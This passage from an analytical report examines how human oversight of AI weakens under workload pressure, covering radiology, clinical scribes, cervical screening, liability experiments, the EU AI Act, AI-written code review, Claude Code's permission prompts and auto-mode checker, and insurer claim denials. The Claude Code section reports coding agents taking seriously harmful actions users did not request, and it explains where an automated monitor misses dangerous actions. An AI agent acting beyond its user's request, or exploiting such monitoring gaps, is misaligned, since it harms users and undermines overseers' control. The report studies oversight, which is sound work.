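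*Burnout crisis in Chinese radiology* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a second Chinese survey, found the opposite. It questioned radiologists and technicians at 68 public hospitals in 2024, and radiologists who had used AI for longer reported less burnout. They may have got used to the software, or those it wore out may have already left. Parikh and Lexa found no other studies that directly tested the link between AI use and burnout with validated measures, and they consider the question open.

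Scans per radiologist doubled in the American blood-clot study. This is stronger evidence on volume because it comes from several years of hospital records, but it covers only one type of scan.

### Half a visit a week

AI note-taking shows more clearly what happens to saved time. Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. They reduce paperwork but leave the diagnosis to the doctor, who could in principle use the saved time to think longer about each patient.

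Two randomised trials found modest savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac's team assigned 238 American physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Physicians using Nabla, one of the two products, cut their documentation time by nearly 10 per cent compared with the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Both products may have reduced burnout. The other trial gave 66 practitioners a scribe at staggered dates over 24 weeks. According to Consultant360, they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on documentation when using the scribe and reported less exhaustion.

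Doctors' own estimates of the time saved can be much higher than the measured figure. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot study in one medical group, software logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day in writing notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants, however, reported saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The logged figure covers only the heaviest users, who should have saved the most. The study found no significant change in burnout.

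The best evidence on extra visits comes from an observational study of five American hospitals. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that clinicians who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw about half an extra patient a week. Those who used a scribe for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes and added one visit a week, according to TechTarget. The time clinicians spent on records outside working hours did not change significantly.

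It is quite possible that most of the saved time went into more work. These clinicians had only about 20 visits a week, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. If each visit lasted half an hour, they had ten hours of appointments a week. If the 16 minutes refer to eight hours of appointments, as a comment by one of the researchers suggests, a clinician saved about 20 minutes a week, and half an extra visit would use up 15 of them. However, the length of a visit is a guess, and clinicians who wanted to see more patients may have been keener to adopt the software.

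Billing data are consistent with this. UCSF researchers compared 698 physicians who adopted scribes with 867 who did not. The adopters billed for 5.8 per cent more work, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Some of the increase may reflect fuller notes that justify higher charges. But where clinics are paid for each visit and not for extra time spent thinking, the multitask model of incentives predicts that saved time will go to more visits.

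### When the alternative is a longer wait

A manager who fills saved time with more cases may be trying to cope with a staff shortage rather than increase profit. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that Britain has 32 per cent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a shortfall of 2,313 full-time posts, and expects the gap to reach 40 per cent by 2030. The College represents radiologists and so has an interest in reporting a shortage, but waiting times support its case. In 2024–25 more than a million imaging studies in England went unreported for longer than the 28-day target, and demand for the most complex scans rose by 9 per cent while the consultant workforce grew by 4.3 per cent. About four-fifths of department heads knew of patients who had got worse because staff shortages delayed their care.

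When readers are in short supply, the break-even condition has to count delays to patients as well as money. Suppose a reader takes 60 seconds per case, and recording a verdict before seeing the AI's output adds six. The reader then completes about 55 cases an hour instead of 60. A profitable company with plenty of applicants can hire more readers and accept a slightly lower margin. In a department that cannot hire, about five patients wait longer every hour, and one of them may have a cancer that nobody has looked at yet. An independent judgment for one patient can then delay care for another, so a manager who cares only about patients might reasonably drop it.

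That defence holds only as long as the department cannot get more staff, and budgets are part of the reason it can't. In 2025, 38 per cent of British radiology departments had a recruitment freeze, twice the share of the year before. The health service meanwhile spent £362 million on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to report its scans, enough to pay about 3,000 full-time consultants. There may not be 3,000 trained radiologists to hire at once, but the shortage seems to be partly due to how the health service spends its money. A faster procedure justified as an emergency measure can also become permanent, since the backlog may never clear.

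British departments report only 62 per cent of their CT scans with their own staff in contracted hours, so the time AI saves will probably go first to replacing overtime and outsourcing. The median consultant's time for training, audit and improving the service has already fallen from eight hours a week in 2015 to six now. A department could use those hours to check whether its readers still catch the AI's errors.

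### The time an independent judgment needs

Readers in England's breast screening programme took a median of 36 seconds and a mean of 69 to examine each woman's mammograms, and they must read at least 5,000 cases a year. At the mean speed, that minimum takes about 96 hours. If recording a verdict before opening the AI's output took five seconds per case, it would add about seven hours a year, far less than the time spent on the first reading itself.

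Much of the time saved by concurrent reading comes from shortening that first look, so it cannot simply be used for it. Time saved on paperwork doesn't have this problem. The 14 to 22 minutes a day that scribes saved in clinics would be enough to record a first verdict on about 160 to 260 cases. Radiologists would need a comparable saving from software that drafts their reports. Among British departments that use such software, 24 per cent say it has reduced their workload, the best result for any use of AI in the census. But this is again the opinion of department heads, and only 11 per cent of departments have tried it.

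The measurements do not establish a minimum time below which judgment stops being usefully independent. English readers sped up by a quarter during a session without a clear loss of sensitivity, but they began at more than a minute per woman and chose their own pace. Nobody knows whether the German radiologists would have found more cancers in the images tagged "normal" if they had spent twice as long on them. Comparing fast and slow readings in existing records won't settle this, because readers slow down for difficult cases. Researchers would have to assign different paces at random, hide the AI's answer until the reader has recorded a verdict, and count the cancers missed at each speed.

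## Rules, payment and liability that protect or remove the independent reading

An organisation may keep an independent reading that fails the break-even condition if a regulator requires it. Payment can also make the reading more profitable, and the threat of lawsuits can make going without it more expensive. Rules have protected the number of readers better than their independence, because an inspector can count readers and cases from ordinary records but will find it much harder to tell whether a reader had already seen someone else's answer.

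### Rules that require two readers

Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every screening mammogram independently. The 12 sites that Eisemann and colleagues studied kept both readers after introducing AI. But for 107,769 women, 23 per cent of the total, both readers used the AI viewer, so both could see the same "normal" tag before opening the images. When only one reader used the viewer, the system did not show the AI's results to the other. The radiologists' software preferences therefore largely determined whether a woman got at least one reading free of the AI's influence.

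| Breast screening in | Rule or payment | Readers per woman | What a reader could see before judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Binding guideline requires two | Two, with or without AI | The AI's "normal" tag, in the AI viewer |
| England | Programme requires two | Two | The first reader's verdict, for about two-thirds of women |
| Capital Region of Denmark | Programme used two until November 2021 | One for about 70 per cent of mammograms, two for the rest | The AI's marks on higher-risk images |
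| United States | Insurers usually pay for one | Usually one | The software's output, with concurrent products |

European guidelines also called for two independent readers, but the Danish programme still moved most women to a single reader. England still uses two and is waiting for results from EDITH. The comparison suggests that a firm requirement helps to keep the second reader, but it can't prove this. Countries that value double reading are more likely to make it compulsory, and these programmes also differ in staffing and funding.

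Even the firm requirements did little to ensure that readers reached their own judgment before seeing another reader's or the software's. England left it optional to hide the first reader's verdict from the second. American labels for computer-aided detection required readers to make their own assessment before looking at the software's answer, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did. A second reader's name appears on the report and the cost appears in the accounts, but a reader who looks at the software's answer too early may leave no trace.

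### What a second reading costs

The cost of double reading depends heavily on what an evaluation includes. Before Charlotte Radiology, the American practice, gave up double reading in 2003, the second radiologist raised sensitivity by 6.6 percentage points and recalls by 1.7 points. Suppose that 600 of every 100,000 women have cancer, a reading costs $10 and each recall costs $200 in further tests. Per 100,000 women, the second reader finds about 40 more cancers for $1.34 million, or about $34,000 each. If arbitration could prevent the extra recalls at no cost, the figure would fall to about $25,000. Neither figure includes the anxiety of false alarms or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

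At the same price per reading, replacing one reader with AI would save a programme about $906,000 per 100,000 women, before the cost of the AI. This assumes $60 for each of the 1,562 extra consensus discussions that Karin Dembrower's team estimated. The programme would therefore save money if the AI cost less than about $9 per examination.

That calculation assumes that the new arrangement finds as many cancers. If each additional missed cancer does $200,000 worth of harm, as in the earlier example, five more misses per 100,000 women would outweigh the saving, even if the AI were free. ScreenTrustCAD, with about 55,000 women, was far too small to rule out a difference of that size. The margin was also small in the British evaluation of computer-aided detection, where replacing the second reader would have cost large units only 23 pence more per woman.

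Some American imaging centres ask women to pay for an extra review that the AI triggers. In the German study, the safety net produced an alert in 0.9 per cent of examinations in the AI group. If an American centre sent the same share to another radiologist at $50 a review, the average cost would be less than 50 cents per woman. A small fee from every woman would more than cover this, so the centre would have a good reason to keep offering the review.

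However, women who can't afford the fee don't get the review, and the review can't catch what the AI misses, because the second radiologist opens the images only if the AI flags something suspicious. The patient pays for the AI to check the first radiologist, but oversight of AI requires a radiologist to check the AI. The second radiologist's judgment also isn't independent if they know the AI flagged the case.

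### A legal limit on slides

American cervical screening had a rule that directly limited how quickly laboratory workers could read samples. In a Pap test, a doctor takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines them under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. As in mammography, most samples are normal, and a tired or hurried reader can easily miss the few that are not.

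Laboratories had strong incentives to hurry. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reports that some charged as little as $1 per test to attract doctors' orders for more profitable work. The same newspaper's *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests* describes "Pap mills" where cytotechnologists read up to four times as many specimens as experts recommended, and says some companies paid them per specimen. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to warn against this kind of piece rate.

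The Wall Street Journal exposed these practices in November 1987. By August 1988, a Senate committee had approved a bill that would make laboratories limit how many smears each employee read, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The resulting law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, led to a federal limit of 100 slides per person in 24 hours. Screeners must spread those slides over at least eight hours, and the limit shrinks in proportion for a shorter day, so someone who screens for four hours may read only 50. Screeners must therefore average at least 4.8 minutes a slide.

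The regulation, quoted in Roberson (2012), also bars employers from using the limit as "an individual's performance target". A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it every six months. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases that screeners have called negative. This can catch missed disease, but it is a weaker check than a fully independent reading because only negative cases qualify, so the rescreener usually knows the first verdict.

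Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, was interviewed for *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). She considered the workload limit one of the main reasons quality had improved since 1988, and thought it had done more good than compulsory tests of screeners' competence. This is an expert's opinion, and some of the improvement may have had other causes, since laboratories had also changed how they prepared slides and begun testing for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Still, ending quotas of more than 200 slides a day plausibly prevented many errors.

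The rest of the rule was less effective. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95 to 99 per cent of cytotechnologists had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. Supervisors evidently set lower limits for few of them. Moriarty feared that some employers would treat the maximum as a quota, and she pointed out that it was not based on evidence. She thought a laboratory should choose the sensitivity it wants and set the limit to match, even if that means 40 slides a day.

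Bredt had never inspected a laboratory that had caught its own staff exceeding the limit. Managers typically checked whether anyone had read more than 100 slides but forgot to lower the limit for short shifts. Gill (2012) told federal advisers that laboratories did not know how to check whether a cytotechnologist was within the limits. Inspection reports from 2024 describe laboratories that still had no working procedure for lowering the limit for shorter shifts.

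If an inspector found that someone had exceeded the limit, the laboratory at least had to rescreen every slide that person had read that day. Mammography has no equivalent rule for images that a radiologist read too quickly or with the AI's marks already visible.

States can set lower limits. California's limit was 80 slides a day when Paxton wrote. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, included a limit of 80 gynaecological slides in its proposed standards of August 2026.

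### What automation did to the limit

In 2003 the FDA approved the first semi-automated device for reading these slides, the ThinPrep imager. It selects parts of the slide for a cytotechnologist to examine. The FDA allowed a cytotechnologist using it to read up to 200 slides a day, twice the manual maximum, and later set a limit of 170 for a rival device.

Regulators and laboratories disagreed for years about how to count these slides, until the FDA settled the matter in 2010. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist finds nothing in the machine's selection, but as one and a half if they then examine the whole slide. A daily allowance of 100 therefore covers 200 slides if none needs a full examination, but only 142 if a fifth do.

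This is a reasonable measure of work, because examining a whole slide takes longer. But each full examination uses as much of the allowance as two more slides read the quick way, so an employer who treats the maximum as a quota gives cytotechnologists a reason to look only at what the machine selected. Bredt noted a similar objection from some people in the field, who felt the counting penalised screeners for finding abnormalities.

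The higher limit also allowed a pace at which people had already begun to miss disease. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research in which cytotechnologists' time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides on which they found abnormalities fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, and false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent. A person taking 3.7 minutes a slide would read about 130 in eight hours, while reading 200 in that time leaves an average of only 2.4 minutes each. The two speeds are not strictly comparable, because looking at selected fields should take less time than searching a whole slide. But Birdsong (2012) cites a study of the ThinPrep system itself, in which accuracy fell significantly once workloads exceeded 100 slides a day.

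At the American health provider Kaiser, another automated system ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal, and the laboratory filed about 20 per cent as negative without a cytotechnologist looking at them, according to CAP Today's *How Pap test automation is playing out*. A Kaiser doctor called this a godsend during a staff shortage and said the system found significantly more cases than cytotechnologists did alone, so the replacement may well have been justified.

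The same machine could also choose which negative slides to rescreen. Kaiser had previously selected them at random, and most turned out to be normal. Choosing the most suspicious slides makes better use of the rescreener's time, but it doesn't show how often the person and the machine both miss the same abnormality. Measuring that requires a sample that includes slides the machine classified as normal. A laboratory could therefore keep meeting the 10 per cent requirement while losing its best measure of the machine's errors.

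### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

Malpractice law could protect independent reading without specifying a procedure, if juries treated independent reading as evidence of care. Michael Bernstein's team tested whether they would in two experiments with members of the public acting as jurors.

In the first experiment, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. Some versions of the story did not mention AI. In others, the AI had either found the problem or missed it too. The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used only the brain case. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 50-year-old emergency patient whose scan the AI correctly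 flagged as abnormal. The radiologist disagreed, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The other half read that the radiologist had interpreted it both before and after seeing the flag.

| Version of the brain-bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
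|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | 56% |
| 2025: the AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025: the AI found the bleed | 73% |
| 2026: the AI found the bleed; radiologist read once, after the flag | 74.7% |
| 2026: the AI found the bleed; radiologist read before and after the flag | 52.9% |

The first experiment suggests that radiologists take a legal risk when they overrule an AI. Jurors blamed them more for wrongly rejecting an AI's flag than for missing the same abnormality without AI, but were no harsher when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist worried about lawsuits would therefore accept doubtful flags. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

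An independent first reading seems to remove most of this penalty. When the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the flag, jurors were about as lenient as in the earlier experiment without AI. This gives hospitals a reason to use a second-reader design, because software that saves the first verdict lets them prove that the radiologist reached it before consulting the AI. In the break-even condition, skipping the first reading increases the hospital's share of the harm.

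Whether the reward is large enough depends on how often such cases arise. If one scan in 100,000 leads to a trial of this kind and losing costs the hospital $1 million, reducing the chance of losing by 22 percentage points is worth about $2.20 a scan. That would pay for 26 seconds of a radiologist's time at $300 an hour, about as long as it took to review the marks from early computer-aided detection. If such trials were a tenth as common, it would pay for less than three seconds. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice would have to weigh for itself the lower legal risk against the longer reading time.

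These experiments are weak evidence about real verdicts. Participants read a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate with one another. Most malpractice cases also end in settlements, although lawyers negotiate those with a possible verdict in mind. In the second experiment's more favourable version, the radiologist read the images before seeing the AI's flag and again afterwards. Participants may have rewarded the extra reading rather than its timing, in which case two readings after the flag would have helped the radiologist just as much.

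The experiment also covers only cases in which the AI was right. Nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). A saved first verdict could hurt the defence. If a radiologist suspected a bleed, then dropped the suspicion because the AI had found nothing, the patient's lawyer could see this in the record. Some hospitals might therefore prefer not to save first verdicts.

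Hospitals can also reduce the penalty for disagreement by giving jurors the AI's error rates. In the 2025 experiment, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but one-third did when told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A hospital needs to keep checking cases that the AI has passed as normal to produce such figures, so this defence also gives it a reason to pay for some independent readings.

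Doctors seem to judge one another in a similar way. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the study included 248 German physicians as well as members of the public in both countries. Participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy, then rated the doctor's choice of dose from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable).

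When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American participants gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who followed the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. Part of that gap could reflect disapproval of the non-standard dose itself. But Americans also rated that dose higher when the AI had recommended it (5.16) than when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice (4.74), so the AI's support made the same treatment look more reasonable. The experiment suggests that replacing juries with medical experts would not remove the pressure to agree with AI, although it did not test the order of judgment and its German physicians came from only four academic hospitals.

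### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. A provider must supply its system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse its output.

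Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They note that it requires awareness of the bias but does not explicitly require reducing it, so a provider might try to comply by adding a warning to the manual. They argue that the law should require measures that work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also warn that people who try too hard to avoid automation bias may reject good advice, as the veterinary radiologists who judged first often did.

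Article 14 requires two people to check an AI system's output only when the system identifies someone remotely, for example by recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users. Even where the requirement applies, the two people may be independent of each other, but neither has to make a judgment before seeing the system's match.

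Article 14 does not specify the order of judgment for other high-risk systems, including medical ones. A hospital could use concurrent reading or a second-reader design and argue that either satisfies the law. Responsibilities are also divided awkwardly, because providers control the interface but employers decide the workload, which is one cause of automation bias. Employers must assign oversight to people with suitable training, authority and support, but the article that sets this requirement does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read a duty to address the bias into it.

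Proving a violation would be difficult. A single wrong decision rarely shows that someone deferred to a machine, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine training materials or check time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective.

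As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The rules for high-risk uses such as biometric identification and recruitment start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original date as August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products, which include AI-enabled medical devices according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, start on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, citing delays to the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. It also lets the Commission limit some obligations where product law already gives equivalent protection.

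Most of those standards are still unfinished. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to cite the latest research on automation bias. The standards could also require certain systems to withhold their answer until the overseer has saved a verdict. A provider could build this into the software, and an inspector could test it in minutes. But the employer would still decide how many cases the overseer had to judge per hour.

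## Human review of AI-written code and AI agents' work under output targets

Some software companies set their output targets openly. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program's code, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged into the shared version.

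Code review resembles concurrent reading because the reviewer starts with the finished code on screen. A radiologist can form an independent judgment of a mammogram in about half a minute, but a reviewer might have to spend a day writing their own solution to judge a day's programming independently. Reviewers therefore seldom have their own answer to compare with the code. This was also true before AI, but the code's author was then a person who had worked through the problem. If an engineer only glances over AI-written code before submitting it, perhaps no person has worked through the problem at all.

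### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Comparing developers before and after they took up AI, the researchers attribute an increase of roughly 1.5 times to the tools, but they cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI.

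The number of developers also grew, so the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

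| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who approves silently may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, just as a radiologist passes most mammograms. But almost all of the reviewers' extra work went into reviews that don't show how closely they read the code.

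Software took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and late in the period the company began to approve some pull requests automatically. A review bot can respond within seconds, but human review remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because more work bypassed the wait for human review.

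Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging. That time includes hours when the code sat waiting, so it does not measure how long anyone spent reading.

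### Why few reverts do not mean few faults

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, declined slightly, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code more often after merging it. Within a week, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

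A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. Developers often fix the fault with new code instead. At the AI usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues did not have the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. An undiscovered security hole would not show up in reverts or fixes.

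Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look better than it is. The company's volume grew by about 9 per cent a month on average. If developers took two months to find a fault, the revert would be counted against a total about 19 per cent larger than the total for the month when the fault was introduced.

The multitask model of incentives predicts that people will neglect careful review when their employer rewards only merged code. The company's experience fits this prediction, but it had no comparison group for the output target, and automated review reached all its developers at about the same time. The researchers also regard the company as an unusually favourable setting for AI, with many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools. It was trying to get more work from its engineers rather than employ fewer of them, although a doubled queue might affect a reviewer the same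 way in either case.

On the evidence so far, the company's shift from human reviewers to bots is closer to erosion than to justified replacement, because human review shrank and nobody has shown that the code stayed as good. The replacement would be justified if the bots catch faults as well as the missing reviewers would have, but nobody has published how many faults either of them caught. Bots built on models similar to the ones that wrote the code might also miss the same faults.

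### Clicking "approve"

Programmers also use AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and can run commands on a computer. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

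A high approval rate could be sensible, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor give a coding task to 1,053 paid testers. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, though the testers who got that far may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. English mammography readers, by contrast, kept finding cancers at about the same rate over 200 cases.

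An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. These counts give a correlation of about 0.09 between the two sets of errors, far below the figure of about 0.5 for radiologists and AI in the Danish screening data. Although the errors were nearly unrelated, adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught so few themselves.

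The testers were not working on their own projects, and approving the command did no damage, so people might take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was promoting the automated check. Its data from real use also favour the automated check, but they are harder to interpret because users chose between the two methods and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

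Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans an agent showed them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. But a user who has just asked for something usually has an idea of how it should be done and can compare the plan with that idea, which is closer to independent judgment than approving the latest in a long series of commands.

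### How experienced users supervise

By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of a study by Anthropic's researchers, reports that new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

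That may be a better use of attention. It also lets an action take effect before the user objects, which matters if the agent has just deleted something. The figures do not show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments. Learning and fatigue could each explain the change, as with the American radiologists' falling rejection rate. People who keep using an agent for months are also likely to be those who trusted it from the start.

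### What replaced the approval request

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. As first released, it let the agent read files and edit code within the project freely. An AI model ran a quick filter on every riskier action, then reasoned at more length about those the filter had flagged. In a test on Anthropic's internal traffic, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4 per cent. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent had to stop and ask the user.

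The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and found that the checker did worse with them included. In breast screening, hiding the first reader's verdict from the second serves a similar purpose. But the checker is only partly independent, because it was also a Claude model and might miss the same problems as the agent.

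The checker also missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

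Replacing the approval request with auto mode therefore seems justified for the average user in Anthropic's experiment, because that user was exercising so little judgment already. It also creates more review work later. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which a person or a tool must also check.

### A doctor's signature on 300,000 denials

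Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023. At that speed, the denials took about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's system, PxDx, compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations not on an approved list. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Each month the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

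The economics resemble the break-even condition. Denying a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so Cigna had often paid such claims without review. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 rejected claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Fully reviewing each claim would have used up that saving. An insurer that wrongly rejects a claim also keeps the money unless the patient objects, and Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to do so.

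If, as the former employees said, the doctors had no medical records in front of them, they could hardly have caught the software's errors even by working slowly. In one case, an outside reviewer who read the record found that a rejected vitamin D test had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One successful appeal is little evidence of how many other denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that it identified only claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right, doctors might have changed few of the results by reading the claims carefully.

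Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple matching software and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and leads to denials of less than 1 per cent of all claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company called the allegation of 1.2-second reviews inaccurate and said its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

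*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes similar pressure in other work. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said she found files with the wrong name or body part and was told to work faster. Nurses had prepared the files, so her account suggests that a quota can weaken a doctor's check regardless of whether a person or a machine did the first part of the work.

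Policyholders in California sued Cigna in July 2023, according to the docket in Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let them proceed with claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) notes that Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was needed.

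One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, but the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) does not affect the other two plaintiffs' case. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a 29 October deadline for their request to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided how closely the doctors looked at the claims.

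Without the leaked records, outsiders would probably have learned little about the speed of these reviews, because a denial letter carries a doctor's signature however long the doctor spent on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers facing similar lawsuits deny that an algorithm handled the claims, and patients may find that hard to disprove.

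### Large samples and few right answers

These cases reflect the pressures of an ordinary business better than breast screening does, but they provide much less information about whether the reviewers were right.

| Evidence | Size | Real work and incentives? | How anyone can tell whether a judgment was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review at the software company | 196,212 pull requests | Yes | Reverts and later fixes, which miss many faults |
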